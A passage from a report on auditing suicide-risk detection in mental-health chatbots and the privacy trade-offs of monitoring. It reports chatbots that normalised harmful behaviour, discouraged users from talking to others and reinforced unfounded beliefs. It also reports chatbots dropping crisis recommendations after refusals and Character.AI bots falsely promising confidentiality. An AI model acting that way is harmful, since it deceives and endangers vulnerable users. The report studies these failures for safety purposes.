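With 600 conversations and no failures, the limit is 3/600, or 0.5%. To show that a system fails at most 5% of people at risk, an operator needs 3/0.05 = 60 confirmed at-risk conversations without a failure. If 1% of conversations are at-risk, it would have to draw about 6,000 at random to find 60. Reading all 6,000 at ten minutes each would take 1,000 hours, ten times as long as reading the Ash sample. If only 0.15% are at-risk, the operator would need about 40,000 conversations.

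Even 6,000 conversations may not be enough, because about half of such samples would, by chance, contain fewer than 60 people at risk. An operator that wants to be 95% sure of finding 60 should plan for about 7,400. If it finds one failure, it needs about 93 confirmed cases to support the same 5% limit, which would take roughly 9,300 conversations.

Drug companies use the same rule when a suspected side effect never appeared in a trial. They can also apply it to subgroups, such as one age group or sex, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety. An operator that wants a separate guarantee for teenagers or Spanish speakers therefore needs about 60 confirmed cases from each group. The guide also includes a caution that the rule can make an unobserved side effect seem more common than it is. Likewise, the 0.5% is an upper limit,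 and Ash's true failure rate may be far lower.

A count of zero also means little if nobody looked carefully. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, written for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the search was before interpreting such a result. Clinicians who read hundreds of harmless conversations may overlook a real case, and the formula does not account for this.

### Looking where problems are likely

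An operator can find more cases for the same effort by sampling some conversations more heavily than others, provided it corrects for the uneven sampling afterwards. Pinterest uses this approach to estimate how often its users see posts that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), written by Pinterest employees, describes the method. Software gives each post a risk score, and posts with higher scores and more views are more likely to be selected, though even the lowest-scoring posts have some chance. A language model then labels the selected posts.

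Analysts can correct for uneven sampling by weighting each selected conversation by one divided by its chance of selection. Suppose a chatbot service has 100,000 conversations and its detector gives 5,000 of them a high score. Reviewers read 500 of those and 500 of the other 95,000.

| Score | All conversations | Reviewers read | Weight of each | At risk in the sample | Estimated total at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
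| High | 5,000 | 500 | 10 | 80 | 800 |
| Low | 95,000 | 500 | 190 | 1 | 190 |

The weighted estimate is that 990 in 100,000 conversations, or about 1%, contained a risk. Without the weights, the operator would conclude that the figure was 8.1%. A simple random sample of 1,000 would have found only about ten at-risk conversations, instead of 81. Pinterest reports a similar gain in three policy areas, where sampling with risk scores found 6 to 11 times as many rule-breaking posts in samples of the same size.

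The gain is smaller than it appears for finding missed cases, though, because most of the 81 cases were ones the detector had already caught. If the detector flags only the high-scoring group, it misses an estimated 190 of 990 cases, or 19%, but that estimate depends on the one case reviewers found in the low-scoring group. If they had found none there, the estimate would have been zero, and if they had found two, it would have been 32%.

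An operator looking for missed cases should weight its sample by a signal other than the detector's score, such as a different model's output or a user's complaint. Ash's judge provided such a signal. Grow Therapy's extra sampling of long conversations could also reveal problems that checks of single messages would miss.

Sampling too heavily from high-scoring items can also make an estimate worse, because the few low-scoring items in the sample then carry very large weights and dominate the estimate. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the risk scores made the confidence interval 46% narrower than sampling by views alone. Raising the scores to the fourth power, which concentrates the sample on the highest-scoring items, made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the scores unchanged.

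### Detecting a change

An audit can go out of date when the service changes its model or gains a new group of users. Repeating the audit with random samples can detect a change in how often the system fails, but the samples have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the failure rate among people at risk had doubled from 5% to 10%, an operator would need about 430 at-risk conversations from before the change and 430 from after it. If 1% of conversations involve someone at risk, that means reading about 43,000 conversations for each audit.

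Hospitals have an easier task because the harm they look for is more common. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* describes a study that reviewed ten randomly selected admissions each quarter at each of 16 hospitals for six years. The researchers expected 25 harmful events per 100 admissions, so 3,840 records were enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 25% fall in that rate.

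After a model update, running the same test conversations on the old and new versions takes much less work. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested 17 chatbots with 150 scripted conversations each. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then kept refusing outside help until the chatbot stopped recommending it or the user had refused ten times. In all five pairs of older and newer versions, the newer one stopped recommending help sooner. In the two OpenAI pairs, the newer versions stopped after about half as many refusals on average.

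A simpler test that checked only first replies would have rated the old and new versions as equally good, because the chatbots recommended outside help in their first reply in 99.7% of all 2,550 conversations.

Scripted tests cannot detect a change in users, such as new slang or a sudden increase in teenagers. To detect one, the operator needs to take regular random samples of recent conversations, using the same method each time. In the Ash audit, the live classifier had caught 52% of the conversations the judge flagged in September and 70% in December. The increase may not be an improvement, because the judge's threshold changed in between. With a threshold of three positive runs in both months, the judge flagged 258 conversations in September and 224 in December, a difference small enough to be chance.

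Pinterest compares weekly averages and alerts a staff member when the change is too large to plausibly be sampling error. The team then labels the same posts again, and experts check the ones that affect the result most, in case the labelling model caused the change. People also label a random part of each sample, because an update to the labelling model could look like a change in what users see.

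When an audit finds missed cases, the detector's scores for these cases help the operator decide whether to lower the threshold or improve the detector. Either way, the operator should test the change on new conversations, because a threshold chosen to catch ten known misses will catch all ten whether or not it catches any others.

### Does giving a hotline number help?

The Ash audit counts a case as a success if the user received crisis resources, whatever happened next. The chatbot calmed one user without mentioning a hotline, and the audit counts that case as a failure, even though the user later wrote that "the urge went away" after the conversation. The paper does not establish whether anyone in the 77 successful cases called a hotline.

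Few people who are shown a hotline may call it. In *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues (2023) report that Google showed an advertisement for the US suicide hotline 16,505 times to people searching for terms related to suicide. This led to 664 clicks and 101 calls, or about one call per 163 showings. At that rate, the 77 Ash conversations would have produced less than one call. A chatbot's recommendation after half an hour of conversation may well be more persuasive than an advertisement, and some of the searchers were probably not at risk. Still, the study shows that the number of times a hotline appears is a poor measure of how many people use it.

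Insel writes that there is little evidence that showing a hotline number works. In the one uptake study Insel cites, about a third of users said they would follow through, but nobody checked whether they did.

People who reach a crisis line may still not get the care it refers them to. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, describes a study by Gould and colleagues of 654 callers whom a US crisis line had referred to health care. About two weeks later, 41.9% said they had followed the referral. The rate was 76.7% among callers who were already in treatment and 26.1% among those who were not. The review rates the study as having a high risk of bias.

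*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. A chatbot had suggested professional or crisis help to 89% of them, and nearly all of those people thought it should. But people who received this suggestion more often were not detectably more likely to contact a professional. The odds that a user had contacted someone they trusted were twice as high when a chatbot had suggested talking to a friend, relative or peer.

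This does not prove that suggesting a friend works better, because people with supportive friends may be more likely both to get that suggestion and to act on it. The result for professional help is also too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit. But the findings give operators a good reason to test both suggestions. The most common reason people gave for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry someone, and a hotline number does not address that concern about friends and family.

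A chatbot can also give the right crisis line number and do harm in the same conversation, and an audit that checks only for crisis resources would miss that harm. In the survey, 54% of participants had used a chatbot that treated harmful behaviour as normal, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief. Among the 21 who had been in hospital for their mental health in the past year, the figure was 90%.

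Repeating the number is not clearly better either. In the tests by Nepal and colleagues, Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always kept recommending outside help through all ten refusals but rarely asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 asked about safety every time but almost always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal. When the chatbots urged a reluctant user to seek help, they asked what was stopping the user in only 2% of replies overall. The study used scripted users, so it cannot show which approach leads more people to get help.

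An operator could randomly assign at-risk users to different ways of offering help and ask them a few days later whether they had contacted anyone. If 10% normally do, a trial would need about 680 users in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%. Grow Therapy has about 1,160 conversations a day, so recruitment would take about four months, assuming that 1% of conversations involve an at-risk user and that each is a different person. Some users would not answer, and those in the most danger might be the least likely to, so the company would also need to ask their therapists.

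## Privacy: who sees the conversation and what can be withheld

Most conversations that people read in a random audit are harmless, and many contain things the user has told no one else. The other monitoring steps also expose private text. The table shows these steps for the woman who wrote "I'm just tired of being here."

| Who sees it | What they see | What could limit this | What the limit costs |
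|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Every message | Running it on her phone or in sealed hardware | The operator can't easily find out what it missed |
| Reviewer | The flagged conversation | Hiding her name and other details | Lost context, and a delay if someone must contact her |
| Therapist or relative | An alert | Leaving out the transcript | The recipient has less evidence of how serious the danger is |
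| Auditor | A random sample | Summaries of many conversations | Rare single failures disappear |
| Court, police or a buyer of the company | Whatever the operator has stored | Early deletion | No late audits, and slow changes are harder to see |

### Hiding names from reviewers

Of the privacy measures, access controls interfere least with detecting problems. An operator can restrict reviewers to the cases in their own queue and log every conversation they open, and the reviewers will still see everything relevant to those cases. But a reviewer who knows the user, or who copies a conversation, can do just as much harm as without these controls, so an operator may want to hide names as well.

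OpenAI has released a free model, Privacy Filter, which finds and masks personal details in text. It looks for eight kinds, including names, addresses, phone numbers and passwords, and is small enough to run on a laptop. The software company Grepture reports that the model found 98.04% of the personal details in a public benchmark. If each detail independently had a 1.96% chance of being missed, the filter would have about a one-in-three chance of leaving at least one visible in a conversation containing 20 (1 − 0.9804²⁰).

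The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open-source model that strips personal data from text* reports that the model has trouble with languages other than English, and that OpenAI recommends human review for sensitive uses. In a suicide monitoring system, one person would then have to read the private text to hide it from another. Masking also does little to protect someone who describes herself as the only midwife on a small island, because that description can identify her without her name.

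Reviewers need some of the masked details. The filter hides dates of birth, but Noora Health's rules can't classify a fever without the child's age. An operator could replace the date with an age, such as "six days old". It could also replace the user's name with a code and let only the staff who contact users look up the name. Reviewers would lose little, though the lookup would add a few minutes in an emergency.

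### Deleting conversations sooner

An operator can't lose, sell or hand over a conversation it has deleted. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, temporary chats don't appear in the user's history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. When a user deletes an ordinary chat, it disappears from the account immediately and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion.

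Thirty days is long enough to review a flag but too short for some other checks. In the invented conversation, the random audit took place six weeks later, when a temporary chat would have been deleted. The operator could draw its audit sample within the first month and keep only those conversations. Risks that build slowly are harder to check for, because nobody knows at the time which ordinary conversations will prove to be early signs. OpenAI's safety summaries are a compromise, since a short note can be kept after the conversation it describes is deleted. But if the note is wrong, nobody can correct it once the conversation is gone.

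Users can easily mistake a setting that hides a chat for one that limits what the company keeps. In October 2026 OpenAI began offering locked chats, which open with a PIN or, on some mobile devices, with a face scan, a fingerprint or the device's usual unlock method. The lock hides a conversation from someone who borrows the user's laptop. Tronco (2026) explains in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* that it doesn't add end-to-end encryption or change how long OpenAI keeps the chat.

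### Reading patterns instead of people

An operator may be able to learn what its users struggle with without reading individual conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic described an early system for this in *Clio* (2024). A language model writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out identifying details. The software uses embeddings to group similar summaries, and a model describes each group. The software drops groups that represent too few people, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts see a map of topics with counts. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the topics with 94% accuracy.

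The method can reveal a detector's systematic errors. Anthropic compared Clio's groups with the flags from its safety classifiers and found that the classifiers wrongly flagged some job seekers' questions about their CVs and missed some harmful translation requests. Grow Therapy's unnecessary interruptions of people with panic-like symptoms might well have formed a visible group too. The three failures among 20,000 Ash conversations would not have, because a rule that drops small groups to protect privacy also drops rare failures. For safety work, Anthropic lets a few authorised staff trace a group back to individual accounts, which restores some detection but reduces privacy.

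Anthropic later used Clio to study emotional conversations. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found that they made up 2.9% of use. Figures like this help an operator estimate a base rate without having staff read thousands of private conversations, although a model can misjudge a conversation when summarizing it, just as an LLM judge can.

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions. *Urania* (2025), from researchers at Google, replaces some of that trust with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what the published result can reveal about any one record. In its simplest form, if D and D′ are two sets of conversations that differ by one, then for any possible result R,

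P(R from D) ≤ e^ε × P(R from D′)

With ε = 1, adding one person's conversation can make a given result at most about 2.7 times as likely. The software achieves this by adding random noise, which hardly affects a topic with 50,000 conversations but can hide one with 20. Suicidal intent expressed in new slang would start out as a topic that small.

### The people who read chats to improve the product

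Strangers may also read chats for reasons other than safety review. Cox describes contractors who sometimes see users' whole ChatGPT conversations. They don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but the company acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

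Reviewing conversations to improve the model can make chatbots safer, since part of this work is training ChatGPT to flatter users less. But a safety reviewer reads a conversation because someone may be in danger, while a contractor working on model improvement may read one simply because it was in the sample. Users can opt out of model improvement by turning off ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting or by using temporary chats, which OpenAI doesn't use to improve its models while they remain temporary. Neither choice exempts a conversation from safety checks.

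An operator should explain the two uses separately, because people who dislike one may accept the other. If a single vague notice covers both, a user who would welcome a clinician's attention in a crisis may stay silent for fear that a contractor will read the conversation. However, asking permission can skew the data, as it may have done in the Ash audit.

### Encryption that shuts out the operator

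OpenAI encrypts conversations in storage and in transit between the user and the company. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) explains that this protection ends when the model processes the text, which is then readable in the computer's memory. A messaging app such as Signal avoids this problem because only the people talking hold the keys, but with a chatbot, one end of the conversation is the operator's own computer.

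Confidential computing is the usual way to keep conversations private from a chatbot's operator. The model runs in a sealed part of a processor that the operator's staff are not supposed to be able to look into. Miller (2026) describes the steps in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*. The hardware signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies which program is running. The user's app compares this certificate with the published fingerprint of the program's source code. If they match, the app sends the prompt, encrypted so that only that program can read it.

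Encryption of this kind need not prevent automated detection, because a classifier can run inside the same sealed machine. The classifier could score the woman's message, display a crisis line and change the chatbot's reply without anyone at the company learning what she wrote. A human reviewer, however, has to read the text outside the machine.

OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (November 2025) said that the company's long-term plans included client-side encryption, in which the user's device encrypts messages before sending them. OpenAI said this would help keep private conversations inaccessible even to the company itself. Fully automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious misuse and critical risks, such as a threat to someone's life, might reach a "small, highly vetted team of human reviewers".

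If nobody at OpenAI can read a conversation, its reviewers can't either, so the plan needs an exception that releases some text. The simplest is to have the sealed program release a conversation when the classifier's score exceeds a threshold. With the example detector and a base rate of 0.15%, it would release about 1% of conversations. Keeping the other 99% sealed would be a large gain in privacy, but about 85% of the released conversations would come from people who were not at risk. Users would also have to trust the threshold, because attestation can prove which program is running today, but an update could make the program release far more conversations.

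Alternatively, the app could ask the user for permission to show the conversation to a reviewer. This suits many people who are frightened by their own thoughts and would give them some warning before an alert goes out, but it is useless against someone planning an attack.

### What has shipped

Consumer ChatGPT still seems to lack the encryption that OpenAI described. The system the company has built since then is for businesses. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for misuse across related interactions. When they find a risk, OpenAI receives its category and severity but not the text. The customer gets the full alert and can share the conversation if it wants to appeal. The one exception to the rule against human access is for images that may show child sexual abuse, which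 OpenAI keeps for manual review. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the system doesn't cover consumer plans.

*OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 25 November OpenAI began testing Private Inference, which uses sealed hardware, with a small group of business customers. Anthropic had required business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic then announced a scheme that lets these customers hold the data themselves.

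Under such arrangements, reviewers at a service like Grow Therapy could still read conversations. A mental health company that built its chatbot on one of these models would be the customer, so its clinicians would have access but OpenAI would not. This would keep detection possible while removing one reader who has no need to see the text. It would not help someone who wants to keep a conversation from the mental health company itself.

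Confer, a chatbot run by Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike, lets only the user read the conversations, according to Constantin (2026) in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds 'a machinery of mass surveillance'*. A service like this can instruct its model to respond well to a suicidal user, but it can't phone the user's sister or run an audit like Slingshot's. Its developers would have to rely on invented test conversations and on real ones that users volunteer.

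Sealed hardware can also leak. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses inexpensive equipment to extract secret keys from current processors when the attacker has physical access to the server. Miller describes another test, in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone using them. OpenRouter, which passes prompts to many AI providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including one that offers only sealed processing. The leak may have been in other software along the way, but the user's secret is exposed either way. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, conclude that the hardware hasn't resolved the conflict between AI and secure messaging.

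*Improving Safety with Privacy*, the outline of a conference talk by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges of this approach. Appeals are an obvious problem for health chatbots. If a false alarm pauses someone's account and nobody can read the conversation, the user can get the decision reversed only by disclosing what they wanted to keep private.

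If the detector runs on the user's phone, the user doesn't have to trust a distant server. Privacy Filter shows that a useful language classifier can be small enough to run there. But users could switch the detector off, people planning harm could study it, and the operator would struggle to measure how many cases it missed. In 2021 Apple proposed checking photos on people's devices for abuse images. It dropped the plan the following year, after critics argued that governments could demand that the same software be used to look for other things.

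### Courts and governments

OpenAI made its promise of encryption while fighting a demand for 20 million ChatGPT conversations from the *New York Times*, which is suing the company over copyright. The conversations were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, so nearly all of them came from people with no connection to the case. OpenAI objected that the newspaper had first asked for 1.4 billion and had rejected narrower searches. It also said it would remove personal details. The newspaper's lawyers are not allowed to publish the conversations. A federal judge upheld the order to hand them over in January 2026. Earlier in the case, a court had required OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, so a lawsuit can force a company to keep conversations beyond even a short retention period.

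Governments ask for much less. From January to June 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for conversation content, 620 for other information such as account details, and 28 emergency requests. The one civil lawsuit sought more conversations than all 146 content requests combined, unless those requests averaged more than about 137,000 conversations each. The counts don't show how many requests OpenAI granted or how many concerned someone's health, but the comparison suggests that someone worried about outsiders reading their chats should think about lawsuits as well as the police.

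### The Character.AI sale

Character Technologies, whose Character.AI app lets people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its assets up for sale. The US Justice Department's bankruptcy office asked for an independent privacy expert, called a consumer privacy ombudsman, to advise the court on which user data the company could sell. Citing the office's court filing, Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the company has 12 million monthly users, who typically spend two hours a day on the app. The office called the company's privacy policy "ambiguous".

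The app's characters were less ambiguous. According to the filing, a chatbot described itself as "a safe, confidential space" when asked about privacy. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) recounts a test by two consumer groups in which a chatbot posing as a therapist promised that everything would stay between it and the user.

Brinsa reports that the lead bidder, a company formed in Delaware on 13 November, offered $10 million for the app, its models, the user accounts and the chats. The deal depends on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without users being asked again. The package includes the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, so the price is less than 50 cents an account even if the app and models are worth nothing. Disney's separate $20 million bid is for a licence to some of the technology, and the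 company says it gives Disney no user data.

US bankruptcy law restricts the sale of users' personal information mainly when the company has promised not to sell it. If the company's privacy policy prohibits transferring this information, the court can approve a sale that breaks this promise only after appointing an ombudsman and holding a hearing. But Character.AI's policy says it may disclose certain information in connection with a sale of company assets, and the company argues that this permits the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that the court has since ordered an ombudsman to review any sale of user data. It cites North Carolina's attorney general, who has joined 41 others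 in objecting to the sale.

An ombudsman can only make recommendations, as one did when the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt and more than 30 states initially objected to the sale of its customers' data. The US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri approved the sale after many of the states had settled their objections.

A health chatbot's safety records would be among the most damaging data to sell, because a list of flagged conversations is a list of people who may have been suicidal. An operator can store these records separately from its other data, delete them on a schedule and promise in its policy never to transfer them. The promise would not make detection less effective, and it would make the stricter bankruptcy rule apply.

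### Where medical confidentiality applies

In the US, whether the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, protects health information depends on who holds it. The law covers health insurers, most doctors and therapists who bill electronically, and companies that handle patient information for them. It probably covers Grow Therapy's coach, which clients use alongside treatment. If a client wrote the same words to ChatGPT, HIPAA would not apply, because OpenAI would not be acting for a health provider or insurer. HIPAA does not cover ChatGPT Health either, so medical records that a patient copies into it are not protected by HIPAA there. Where HIPAA applies, it permits an alert, because a provider may disclose information to someone who can prevent a serious and imminent threat.

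The Supreme Court's decision in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996) usually lets patients keep their conversations with a licensed psychotherapist out of evidence in federal court. Chatbots aren't licensed, so their users can't count on this protection, even if the conversation felt like therapy.

Other US laws protect some of the health information that HIPAA doesn't cover. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises. In 2023 it required the online therapy company BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million for sharing customers' health information with advertisers. California treats some mental health apps as health care providers under its medical confidentiality law. Washington State's My Health My Data Act covers health information outside HIPAA, including conclusions that a company draws from other data, so it could cover a suicide-risk score. Under the act, a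 company needs consent to collect more health information than its service requires and a signed authorisation to sell any of it. However, the act doesn't count a transfer of data in a bankruptcy as a sale if the buyer takes over the business and complies with the act.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to ordinary chatbots as well as clinics. It puts health data in a special category that a company may process only on certain grounds. The obvious ground for a chatbot is explicit consent. Another allows processing to protect someone's life, but only if the person is physically or legally unable to consent, and most people writing to a chatbot about suicide are able to. The UK's version adds a ground for safeguarding people at risk. Uncertainty about the rules led Facebook to leave out the EU when it introduced software to detect suicidal posts in 2017.

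GDPR also requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, a US bankruptcy sale might not override GDPR or California's privacy law, so a buyer may inherit these duties.

### Do people say less when someone may be listening?

Two experiments suggest that people hold back more when they think a person is involved, although neither tested a modern chatbot. In one, *It's only a computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had 239 people talk about themselves to an animated interviewer. Some were told that a person was controlling it and others that it was automatic. Those who believed it was automatic reported less fear of disclosing things, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose, whether or not a person was really in control. A notice that staff may read a chat could also make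 people hold back, though a reviewer who might look later is probably less inhibiting than one who is there now.

A monitored chatbot can honestly promise confidentiality only with exceptions. In *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information and Seek Future Health Care* (1997), Ford, Millstein and colleagues compared this kind of promise with a promise of complete confidentiality. They randomly assigned 562 teenagers to hear a recorded doctor promise complete confidentiality, promise it with exceptions, or not mention it. Of those who heard either promise, 46.5% were willing to discuss sensitive subjects, compared with 39% of those who heard none. But 72% would return to the doctor who promised complete confidentiality, compared with 62% for the doctor who explained the exceptions.

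These were teenagers' stated intentions after hearing a recording, so the size of the effect on a chatbot's users could be quite different. As an illustration, suppose 1,000 people at risk would confide in a fully private chatbot, and its replies alone would lead 200 of them to get help. If monitoring reduced the number who confide by 14%, the relative fall in Ford's second comparison, 860 would remain. Alerts and reviewers would then have to raise the share who get help from 20% to just over 23% to keep the total at 200.

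Good human follow-up could plausibly achieve that, but only showing a hotline number probably couldn't, and it doesn't require human readers. An operator could measure the effect on disclosure by giving random groups of new users truthful notices with different wording and comparing how many users in each group mention distress.

### When to leave a conversation private

Marlinspike objects to all such monitoring, calling it "a machinery of mass surveillance". Once a company can search every conversation for suicidal thoughts, it can also search for political opinions or plans to have an abortion, and a government may order it to. The Character.AI case raises the further worry that the company may not own the conversations for long. Privacy also has value even when nobody misuses the data. Brinsa criticises ChatGPT for lacking parental alerts, but still thinks teenagers should be able to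 ask an embarrassing question without a parent's approval.

The first argument for intervention is that some people can't protect themselves by changing a setting. Someone in a crisis may want help but be unable to ask for it, and a child may not understand the danger. A person whom a user plans to attack has no say in whether the user's conversation stays private.

These arguments support different rules for different risks. An adult who is a danger only to themselves could decide in advance whether a flag allows a human reviewer to read the conversation, much as Trusted Contact lets them choose a friend to alert. Automated help would continue either way. This would respect people who want privacy, but it would miss some who declined review when they were well and would have been glad of it later.

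When a user may be a threat to someone else, reading the conversation can't depend on the user's permission. If OpenAI had received only a category and a severity rating for the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, it could still have banned the account, as it did. But it would have had no conversation to judge, and it could have told the police only that a program had found a risk of violence. A service that wants to be able to report such threats therefore needs a way to open a conversation against the user's wishes, and it should tell its users so.
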